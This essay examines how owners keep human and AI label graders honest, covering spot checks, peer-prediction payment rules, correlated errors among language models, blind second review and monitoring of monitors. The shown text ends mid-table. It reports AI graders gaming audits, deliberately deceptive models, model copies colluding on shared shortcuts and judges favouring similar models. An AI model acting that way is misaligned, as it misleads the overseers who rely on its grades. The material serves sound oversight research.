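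To check whether the grader has only learned to pass the audits used in training, the owner can keep other audits out of training, including spot checks of real work and kinds of planted error that the grader has never seen. A large gap between the two sets of results suggests that it has. If the developer then trains on the reserved audits to close the gap, the owner needs new ones.

Money can still influence the company that supplies the grader. Suppose a supplier could save one cent per verdict by quietly switching from a model that is right 93% of the time to a smaller one that is right 90%. To make the switch unprofitable if the expert panel checked 0.25% of the verdicts, the contract would need a penalty of about $133 for each wrong verdict the panel found. That risk would be harsh for one labeller, but a company can spread it over many contracts.

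## Can graders be paid for agreeing with one another instead?

Gold questions and spot checks deter shirking only while the owner keeps buying trusted labels. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to work without trusted labels. The owner pays each grader according to how their reports compare with other graders'. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the first peer prediction rule in 2005. The idea appeals most to owners who can't get expert judgements or can't afford many. Its weakness is that graders can agree without doing the work.

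### Paying for matching answers

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two graders when their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two strangers saw the same image and earned points if they typed the same description. The game produced image labels cheaply, but it rewarded players for guessing what a stranger would write, so a player who recognised an Iberian lynx would do better to type just "lynx".

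The same thing happens when reviewers look for rare faults. Suppose 8% of labels are bad, and two reviewers each judge good and bad labels correctly 90% of the time. Good labels are so common that more than half of the apparent faults are false alarms. A reviewer who sees a fault should therefore expect the other to flag the label only 45% of the time, so passing the label pays better even if the other reviewer is honest.

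Graders paid for agreeing with one another can drift into passing everything. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies graders who see quality on a sliding scale but can report only "high" or "low". A grader with a borderline item considers which report a colleague is more likely to make. If the answer is "high", the grader starts calling borderline items high, which makes "high" a safer guess for everyone else. Under fairly general conditions, the borderline keeps moving until everyone gives the same report about everything.

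### Subtracting agreement across different items

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction. The owner pays two graders for matching on the same item, then subtracts the same amount if their answers to two different items match. For example, if both choose A on comparison 1, each earns a point. The owner then takes the first grader's answer to comparison 2 and the second grader's answer to comparison 3. If those are also the same, each loses a point. Over many comparisons, the average score is

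agreement on the same items − agreement on different items,

which is the top half of the formula for kappa. The table uses comparisons in which A and B are equally often right, and the same careful and length-picking labellers as the earlier discussion of kappa.

| Pair | Same item | Different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful, each right 90% of the time | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| One careful, one tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
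| Both always click A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both pick the longer answer | 96% | 50% | 0.46 |

Always clicking A now earns nothing, and the correction also rewards reviewers for flagging rare faults. In the earlier example, reviewers flag 16% of labels overall, but when one reviewer sees an apparent fault, the other has a 45% chance of flagging it. Flagging it therefore earns an expected 0.29 points (45% − 16%). Passing it loses an expected 0.29 points, because the other reviewer has a 55% chance of passing it, compared with 84% for labels overall.

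The rule has two problems besides the one in the last row of the table. First, if both graders reverse every answer, they score 0.32, the same as honest graders. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) shares this limitation, since its proof that honesty scores highest under a related rule holds only up to a consistent relabelling of the answers. Second, if every comparison is a close call that splits careful people 55 to 45, two of them score only 0.005, so covering $0.20 worth of effort would take $40 a point.

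### The cheap signal

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, in their model, every grader earns more when all work honestly than in any other equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no grader can gain by being the only one to change. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) reached a similar result in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, using a different payment rule for graders who each make one of two possible observations.

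Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) object in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that such proofs assume each grader can observe only one thing about each item. But someone marking an essay can either study the argument, which takes effort, or glance at the essay's length and formatting, which takes almost none and shows every grader much the same thing.

The table shows a labeller's average gain per comparison, minus the cost of effort, assuming each point is worth $1 and careful reading costs $0.20 per comparison.

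| The labeller | If the others read carefully | If the others pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 12 cents | −12 cents |
| Picks the longer answer | 8 cents | 46 cents |

Careful reading is an equilibrium, because a labeller who switched to judging by length alone would lose four cents. Picking the longer answer is also an equilibrium, and it pays nearly four times as much. The correction can't remove this second equilibrium, because length varies from item to item, just as quality does.

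Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that no formula based only on the graders' reports can guarantee a solution to this problem. Suppose one group of graders reports quality, another reports some feature that is easier to check, and the two sets of reports have exactly the same statistical pattern. The formula must pay both groups the same because it uses only their reports. The second group is better off because it gets the same pay for less effort.

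The theorem covers only rules that work without advance knowledge of how careful graders' reports should look. An owner who knew that careful graders agree 82% of the time could be suspicious of 96% agreement. The theorem also shows only that each such rule fails in at least one setting. Honest work can still pay best if the low-effort feature is hard to agree on or if careful graders agree very closely.

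### Why flat pay can need fewer trusted labels

An owner with a few trusted labels could use them to disrupt the equilibrium in which graders agree without doing the work. In a hybrid scheme, the owner spot-checks a random share of the items, pays for agreement with the trusted label on those, and uses peer prediction on the rest. More simply, the owner could still spot-check but pay a flat amount for the unchecked items.

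In the same example, suppose a checked label earns $10 if it matches the expert panel's. Careful labellers match 90% of the time and length-pickers 60%, so careful reading raises the expected pay for a checked label by $3. If unchecked labels earn flat pay, careful reading is worthwhile when p × $3 is at least $0.20, which means checking about 7% of labels.

The hybrid needs a higher audit rate than flat pay does. If everyone else is picking the longer answer, a labeller who starts reading carefully also loses 38 cents of peer pay on each unchecked label. Spot checks have to make up for that loss too, which takes an audit rate of about 17%. Ensuring only that careful labellers as a group earn more than length-pickers as a group takes about 11%, which is still more than flat pay needs. Larger peer payments widen the gap between the hybrid and flat pay.

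Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved this in general. A hybrid needs at least as many trusted labels to make the honest equilibrium the best one for everyone as flat pay needs to make honest work the best choice whatever other graders do. The result holds if, with no spot checks and no cost of effort, the lazy equilibrium exists and pays more than the honest one. Under mild assumptions, the rules they examined from twelve earlier papers, including the Dasgupta–Ghosh correction, met this condition.

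Several other conditions matter for a feedback pipeline:

- In the main model, every grader sees the same cheap signal for free, and it has nothing to do with quality.
- The reward for matching a trusted label is fixed, and the owner wants to save trusted labels, not money. This suits course marks better than wages.
- The chance of a spot check doesn't depend on what graders report.
- The goal is to make honesty the best outcome. Peer prediction can make honesty one possible equilibrium with no trusted labels at all, as in the table above.

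### A common scale for the two methods

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It rates a peer-prediction rule by the share of items an owner would have to spot-check to motivate effort equally well. A score of 0 means the rule is no better than paying at random, and 1 means it is as good as checking every item.

One simulation modelled 50 workers on 500 four-way labelling tasks, with five workers on each task and error rates taken from a real Mechanical Turk job. Workers earned more the more colleagues they outscored. When workers put in 60% effort, simple output agreement motivated them better than spot-checking 60% of tasks. A generalised version of the Dasgupta–Ghosh correction did slightly worse than spot-checking 50%. Peer rules did poorly when effort was low, because comparing someone with colleagues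 who are mostly guessing is a poor measure of that person's work.

In the example pipeline, paying for agreement would replace 50,000 expert judgements if it matched a 50% audit rate, although putting five labellers on every comparison would require 400,000 extra labels. But the simulated workers honestly reported what they saw, and those who skipped the work guessed independently. They could not coordinate on response length or on always clicking A, which is why uncorrected output agreement did so well.

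Xu, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the disagreement. Their workers compete for pay, while Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown add up separate payments for each item. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also let the owner adjust the size of the payments, and they leave out the shared signal that workers can get with little effort. The first two are reasonable objections to applying the 2016 result to paid work. On the third, they concede that such signals are potentially a very strong criticism of peer prediction, and give the example of a labeller who judges chatbot answers by how authoritative they sound instead of whether they are true.

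A possible remedy by Kong and Schoenebeck pays careful graders extra for predicting what careless ones will say. It assumes that careful graders know everything careless graders know, and someone who has read both answers can usually also tell which one looks better at a glance.

### Checking the rarer answer more often

An owner can also use fewer trusted labels by making the chance of a spot check depend on what the grader reports. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, worked out the best way to do this for students who mark each other's work as good or bad. A student earns a reward only if a teaching assistant checks the mark and agrees with it.

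In one example, 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants are right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort. A lazy student's best guess is "good", which an assistant would confirm 74% of the time. If the owner checks every mark with the same probability, that probability must be at least 50% to make careful marking worthwhile.

The better scheme checks 29% of "bad" marks but 10% of "good" ones. A student who always writes "good" is usually right but rarely gets paid, while one who always writes "bad" is checked more often but is usually wrong. Both earn the same on average, and neither does better than a careful student. With three students per assignment, the assistant must check 18% of assignments instead of 50%. With ten students, the figure rises to 23%, because it is more likely that at least one of them writes "bad".

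Honesty remains each student's best choice whatever the others do, so this scheme strengthens the case for spot checks without peer payments. It would suit reviewers who pass most labels and flag a few, but it saves nothing on comparisons where A and B are equally common. The model also assumes that a student who skips the work knows nothing about the assignment. If glancing at the assignment's length helped that student, the owner would have to check more.

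### Do people choose the honest equilibrium?

In the first controlled experiment to test this, people mostly chose the lazy strategy of giving the same answer every time. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, recruited more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to play a Halloween game. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from a house that gave them out in unknown proportions, then told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid players according to how their claims compared. Under one payment rule, honest players could expect $0.91 a round, while players in a group that always named the same sweet earned $1.20 or $1.50 each.

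Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds and could see earlier claims but couldn't talk. When coordinating paid more than honesty, most players coordinated. When the researchers changed the payments so that naming the same sweet no longer paid, players stopped doing it but didn't become honest. In a version without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful.

Honest reporting took no effort in this game, and the instructions made clear that false claims were acceptable. The experiment therefore shows that peer payments can lead people to misreport when they would otherwise have been honest. It doesn't show whether such payments can motivate people to do tedious work.

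A newer experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested that and got a better result. It used a rule simple enough to explain to participants. Someone who answers "yes" earns the share of people who say yes minus the share everyone expected beforehand, and someone who answers "no" earns the expected share minus the actual one. If everyone gives the same answer, nobody gets anything. Participants could either do a tedious task to learn something about the right answer or guess. Compared with a flat fee, paying for accuracy raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points, and peer betting raised it by nearly two-thirds as much.

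This is good evidence that peer payments can motivate effort, but the underlying theory assumes that people who skip the task have nothing to coordinate on. The owner also has to know beforehand what share of "yes" answers to expect.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 peer rules and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people truthful. Most rules are too complicated to explain, and people can't follow an incentive they don't understand. One of the more promising trials randomly assigned 1,284 Prolific participants to three payment schemes for making forecasts. Participants paid for predicting what a group of proven forecasters would say were more accurate than those whose pay didn't depend on their answers, but a group of proven forecasters is already close to a source of trusted labels.

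Limited evidence from classrooms favours spot checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a flat-pay scheme with spot checks by teaching assistants worked well in a large class over three years. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated peer-prediction rules on three million existing assessments from the online course platform edX, including what would happen if students coordinated on a signal that took little effort. The students in that study never faced the payments.

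### Peer prediction for language models

AI graders don't earn wages, but a developer can use peer scores to compare models or as a reward in training. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did both. A small language model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The other model's score is

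log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

An answer scores well if it makes other answers easier to predict.

In the training experiment, the researchers lowered the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer scores to choose the better and worse answers for 120,000 training pairs. Training on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge.

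The scores were much less reliable in some other tests. Across different pairings of expert and model, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on between 44% and 81% of questions, where chance would give 50%. Larger experts could be worse. With a half-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between peer scores and correct answers was 0.19, but with a seven-billion-parameter one it was −0.16. Asking a seven-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly gave 0.24. (Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low.)

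Qiu and colleagues also found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy varied by topic, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Much of the work in a feedback pipeline is closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

The result also depended on how many models were deceptive. In one test with four copies of the same Llama model, a seven-billion-parameter expert gave honest copies higher scores when only one copy was deceptive, but lower scores when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The paper's theorems cover a single model deceiving alone, not several deceiving together.

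Models trained on similar data probably share at least two kinds of low-effort signal. One is a general habit, such as writing in a confident tone, and subtracting agreement across different items removes much of its value. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods for scoring written answers, some of which subtract a text's agreement with an unrelated reference. These scores were much harder to inflate with tricks such as empty filler sentences than an AI judge's ratings, although the judge's ratings correlated best with people's.

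The other kind is a mistake tied to a particular item, such as a false date that two models both learned from the same web pages. Subtraction doesn't remove the reward for sharing that mistake, because the models agree on this item and not on unrelated ones. Suppose two AI graders are right on 80% of comparisons and make identical mistakes on the other 20%. They agree every time and score 0.50 under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. Two graders that are each right 90% of the time but make unrelated mistakes score 0.32.

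Human graders need to agree on a shortcut, but copies of one model already share the same ones. Training them on peer scores also changes all the copies together, which is closer to collusion than to one grader cheating alone. The Llama experiment doesn't fully test this danger, because the researchers collected the answers and scores before training and didn't update them as the model changed.

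## Does adding another reviewer help?

Two graders who share a mistake can earn peer payments for it, and shared mistakes also limit what an extra reviewer can catch. If three reviewers each miss 20% of bad items, work separately and make unrelated mistakes, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of bad items.

Now suppose a quarter of each reviewer's misses are shared errors, which every reviewer makes on the same items for the same reason. These account for 5% of the bad items, and no number of similar reviewers will catch them. On the other 95%, each reviewer independently misses about 16%. The share of bad items that all n reviewers miss is

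s + (1 − s) × [(m − s) / (1 − s)]ⁿ,

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and s is the share of bad items that everyone misses.

| Reviewers | All miss, unrelated mistakes | All miss, a quarter of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 5.1% |

The second reviewer is still valuable, but the third removes only two percentage points and the fourth 0.3.

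In the table, one flag is enough to stop a label, so false alarms accumulate too. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of good labels, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will flag 14%, or about 13,100 of the 92,000 good labels in the example pipeline. A majority vote would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.7%, but two misses would then be enough to let a bad label through. The panel would miss about 10% of bad labels even without shared errors.

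### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy.

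A grader can also share mistakes with the model it is grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

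These results don't show how often two graders would pass the same bad label. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured something closer to that, using 15 models and a large set of true and false claims. If two graders accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that unrelated mistakes would produce.

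The researchers tested whether it helps to pair models from different families (different developers' model series). They used simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

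In the example pipeline, the AI grader passes 2,400 of the 8,000 bad labels. The table uses those correlations to show how many of those 2,400 would also get past a second grader, which helps explain why the gain is small.

| Second grader | Its miss rate | Correlation | Bad labels that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 30% | 0 | 720 |
| Different family | 30% | 0.26 | about 1,160 |
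| Same family | 30% | 0.36 | about 1,320 |
| Same family, more accurate | 20% | 0.36 | about 1,010 |

The more accurate grader from the same family leaves fewer bad labels than the grader from a different family that is only as accurate as the first. That advantage would disappear if the same-family grader's errors had a correlation above about 0.46 with the first grader's. An owner should therefore test pairs of graders on the same planted errors and count how many both miss, instead of choosing graders by developer.

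An owner can find some shared errors without trusted labels by asking graders about opposite claims separately, as Gorbett and colleagues did. If two graders both accept that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, that 61 is more than 72, both have made a mistake. In a feedback pipeline, the opposite claims could be that answer A is better and that answer B is. But graders who consistently prefer the wrong answer never contradict themselves, so the true number of shared errors may be higher than this check finds.

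### How many votes is a panel worth?

To work out how many independent votes a panel is worth, Kohli divided the number of judges, n, by the design effect, the same correction as for spot checks that come in bunches. With ρ̄ as the average correlation between judges' errors, the result is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄).

The nine judges in that study had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping, calculated that its 21 judge set-ups were also equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

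Results conflict on whether panels of AI reviewers are worthwhile. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members. Kohli's panel was less accurate than its best member on three of four datasets and only 0.2 points better on the fourth, though a pipeline owner would need trusted labels to know which member was best. Results also conflict on whether models from the same family make more similar errors. The average correlation in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but in Kohli's study, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies.

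Correlations between pairs of reviewers can't show how often a whole panel misses the same item. If each pair among three reviewers misses 5% of bad items together, all three might miss the same 5%, or there might be no item that all three miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 of 330, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. These models were solving problems, not grading, and 17 is a small number, but the result suggests that even in a very large panel, every reviewer can miss the same substantial share of bad items.

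Some shared errors may come from the instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 high-confidence mistakes by a specialised grading model with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation the paper considers is that the written criterion pointed clearly to one answer while the official label gave another. Another reviewer using the same criterion would probably repeat the mistake, so the owner should check the criterion and the label first.

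### When AI agents review one another's work

A team can also miss a problem because each member leaves it to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation and attract views, goals that also conflicted.

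Each team had a project manager, who divided the work among eight coders. The coders couldn't talk to each other. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points each team scored above or below a single agent, first for the ordinary team and then for one with a safety lead and a written safety specification.

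| Model | Sepsis, ordinary team | Sepsis, lead and specification | News, ordinary team | News, lead and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | +25 | −3 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −7 | −17 | −1 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | +1 | −12 | −8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +18 | −14 | −2 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | +6 | −15 | −4 |

More capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Mythos Preview, the most capable, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Agents also wrote consulting proposals for ten scenarios. Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, but the gaps were smaller for most of the other models.

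On the two software tasks, the researchers tried having coders review each other's work, giving each coder a separate reviewer, and having the manager review everything. Coders had to keep revising until the reviewer approved. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety didn't close it either.

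In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. Appointing a lead without the specification gave less consistent results, and the specification alone usually helped only modestly.

An AI model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Teams on the sepsis task were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task, but only 16% on the news task, where the link was not statistically significant.

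The study is only indirect evidence about grading. The agents were choosing between safety and another goal, so a lower safety score isn't the same as a higher miss rate. Part of the remedy's effect may also come from making agents more cautious. Coders worked on separate parts of a program, whereas someone reviewing a comparison sees the whole item. The closest parallel in a feedback pipeline is a problem that becomes visible only across many labels, such as reviewers regularly passing confident but false answers. Nobody who checks labels one at a time is responsible for looking for it. All the models came from one developer, Anthropic, so teams of other models might behave differently.

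### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. A classic study, described in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 medicines. If the second nurse had caught 80% of the errors the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6 per 1,000. The study's authors doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

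Other evidence is weak. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched to one checker for medicines that had previously needed two. Staff reported four errors in the seven months after the change and five in the same months of the previous year. With so few errors, the comparison could have missed a large difference, and incident reports leave out errors that nobody noticed.

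*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. But it cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors. Most studies in that review did not define or measure how well nurses followed the rule that the two checks should be independent.

A form can have two signatures even when only one person checked. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, double-checking ranges from independent checks to "primed" ones, in which the second nurse mainly confirms the first nurse's answer. Common obstacles include interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low. In a hospital simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. Only 48% checked the dose, and fewer than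 30% completed each of the other steps. Double-checking may therefore have had disappointing results partly because staff didn't do the checks.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers can also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a simulated baggage search, published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed targets about four times as often when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide more quickly that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the change is that they are more reluctant to report a target.

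Targets are even rarer in real searches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

Airports try to counter the effect with threat image projection, which is essentially a way of planting errors for security staff to catch. Software adds a fake threat, such as a picture of a weapon, to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners then see a message that the threat was fake if they flagged the bag, or that they missed it if they didn't. This way, screeners encounter threats more often and get immediate feedback, and supervisors can estimate each screener's miss rate.

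Experiments offer limited support for this approach. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tested in the laboratory. Only inserting short periods in which targets were common and searchers got feedback improved detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms. Adding more common targets didn't help people find the rare ones, and neither did having two people search together. Threat images provide feedback but usually appear one at a time, so they only partly resemble the successful remedy.

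*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. The test images might still help when only one person screens each image. None of these experiments tested threat images at a working airport checkpoint, so we can't tell from them how well the images work there.

If the effect also applies to reading text, adding reviewers in sequence could make the later ones less accurate. In the example pipeline, 8% of all labels are bad, but only 2.7% of the labels that the AI grader passes are bad. Suppose a human reviewer would miss 20% of the bad labels in an unfiltered batch but 40% in a batch the AI grader has passed. The two checks together would then miss 12% of bad labels instead of 6%, even if their mistakes were otherwise unrelated.

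The owner could plant errors to raise the share of bad labels. A batch of 5,000 labels that had passed the AI grader would contain about 134 bad ones, and adding about 400 planted errors would raise the share to 10%. The laboratory results suggest grouping some of the planted errors together and telling reviewers soon afterwards which ones they missed, while watching for an increase in false alarms. An AI grader that judges each label in a fresh session shouldn't need this, because it has no record of how rare the errors have been.

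### How to design a useful second check

The second reviewer should judge the item before seeing the first verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight models 20 texts to score from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a low score that the researchers had chosen at random but attributed to an earlier judge. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in those runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's average score barely changed.

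The researchers also tested the effect on a company's classification data, for which people had supplied the correct labels. Showing the judge a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of its correct judgements to the wrong label. In the scoring test, neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the judge to ignore the earlier score reduced the main effect. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is therefore safer.

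Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second may not be enough if the verdict influenced the evidence. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an AI system that looks for illegal cryptocurrency payments. One agent gathered evidence after seeing a risk score, and an AI judge then reviewed that evidence. Removing the score from the judge's prompt didn't remove its influence, because the evidence still reflected it. A blind second reviewer in a feedback pipeline should therefore start from the original prompt and answers, not from the first reviewer's notes or selected quotations.

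Giving the second reviewer better information can help more than choosing a different model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a company's study of AI judges, describes a case in which a user asked a chatbot what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot replied that the passages it had found didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot. Additional judges that saw only the answer would probably have missed the error too.

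The study tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten. On one dataset, giving them the source raised their balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on good items and on bad items, and 50% is chance.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, found that giving reviewers sources can also remove many of their shared errors. They changed numbers in true statements and asked three small models to check the results. Of the 214 changes that a stronger model could detect, 15.9% were missed by all three models, about three times as many as would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. When the models also saw a trusted reference, at least one of them caught each change. This test was easy because each reference directly contradicted the altered number, but on 190 false scientific claims, the number that all three missed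 also fell from ten to zero.

References can make models more likely to miss some errors. When Zhou and Lin tested models on self-contradictory statements, the models wrongly accepted about 1% without references and 14% with them. One reviewer could therefore look for contradictions within the answer without references, while a second checks the answer against its source.

Items that reviewers agree on still need checking. In the altered-number test, checking only the disagreements against references let through 20% of the false statements, all of which every reviewer had missed. Spot checks should include a random share of the items that every reviewer passed.

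Finally, one named person should be responsible for the result. The AI teams study supports this only indirectly, but it takes little work compared with another full review. In the example pipeline, the dataset's owner could put one person in charge of the quality of all 100,000 labels and give them a written list of the errors that the checks must catch. That person should look for patterns across the reviewers' work and have the authority to change the instructions or reject a batch.

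## Who checks the last checker, and how many layers are enough?

The person in charge of a dataset can shirk too, by signing off on the results without looking at them. Someone else could check the sign-off, but that person might also shirk, so each layer of checking seems to need another one above it.

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". AI judges raise the same problem. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) warns of "infinite monitoring chains" when experts grade other experts and nobody knows the right answers. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of how AI models reason about Romanian laws, adds that an AI judge with similar training to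 the models it monitors may fail to detect their most common failures.

But an unreliable checker can still be useful. In *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992) modelled an inspector who takes a bribe, knowing that another officer may find out and demand a bribe in turn. Suppose the penalty for taking a bribe is $100 and the second officer finds out half the time. The inspector expects to lose $50 if the second officer is honest, and still expects to lose $25 if that officer will keep quiet for $50. Mishra (2004) explains in *Corruption* that the extra layer makes bribes less attractive even when the second officer is corrupt.

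Hurwicz also suggests arranging three guards in a circle. The first protects the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. This works if being watched makes each guard honest. But if all three stop watching, nobody reports them, just as nobody loses pay when every worker approves every image without looking.

### Taking money from the till

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that makes a monitor do the job without a second monitor. Rahman's 2010 draft introduces it with a story about Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, whose job is to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. Ann is too busy to count it herself. If she pays Bob extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting. Flat pay gives him no reason to lie, but no reason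 to count either.

Ann solves this by secretly taking some money from the till now and then. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On other nights, she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid, while Ann can judge his report without counting anything.

Police forces have used similar tests. Internal investigators dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers, then checked whether the officers turned in the wallets with all the money.

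The formal version has a worker, a monitor and a principal, who runs the scheme. Working takes effort worth $1 to the worker, and watching takes effort worth $1 to the monitor. A monitor who watches learns for certain whether the worker worked, and one who rests learns nothing. The scheme runs as follows:

1. The principal secretly asks the worker to work, with probability μ, or to shirk.
2. The principal separately asks the monitor to watch, with probability σ, or to rest.
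3. A monitor who was asked to watch reports whether the worker worked, without knowing what the principal asked the worker to do.
4. The monitor earns 1/μ dollars for reporting work when the principal asked for work, 1/(1 − μ) dollars for reporting shirking when the principal asked for shirking, and nothing for any other report.
5. The worker earns 1/σ dollars if the principal asked for both work and watching, and the monitor reports work.

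If the principal asks for work 95% of the time, the monitor's two payments are 1/0.95 = $1.05 and 1/0.05 = $20. The table shows what a monitor who was asked to watch can expect.

| The monitor | Average pay | Effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
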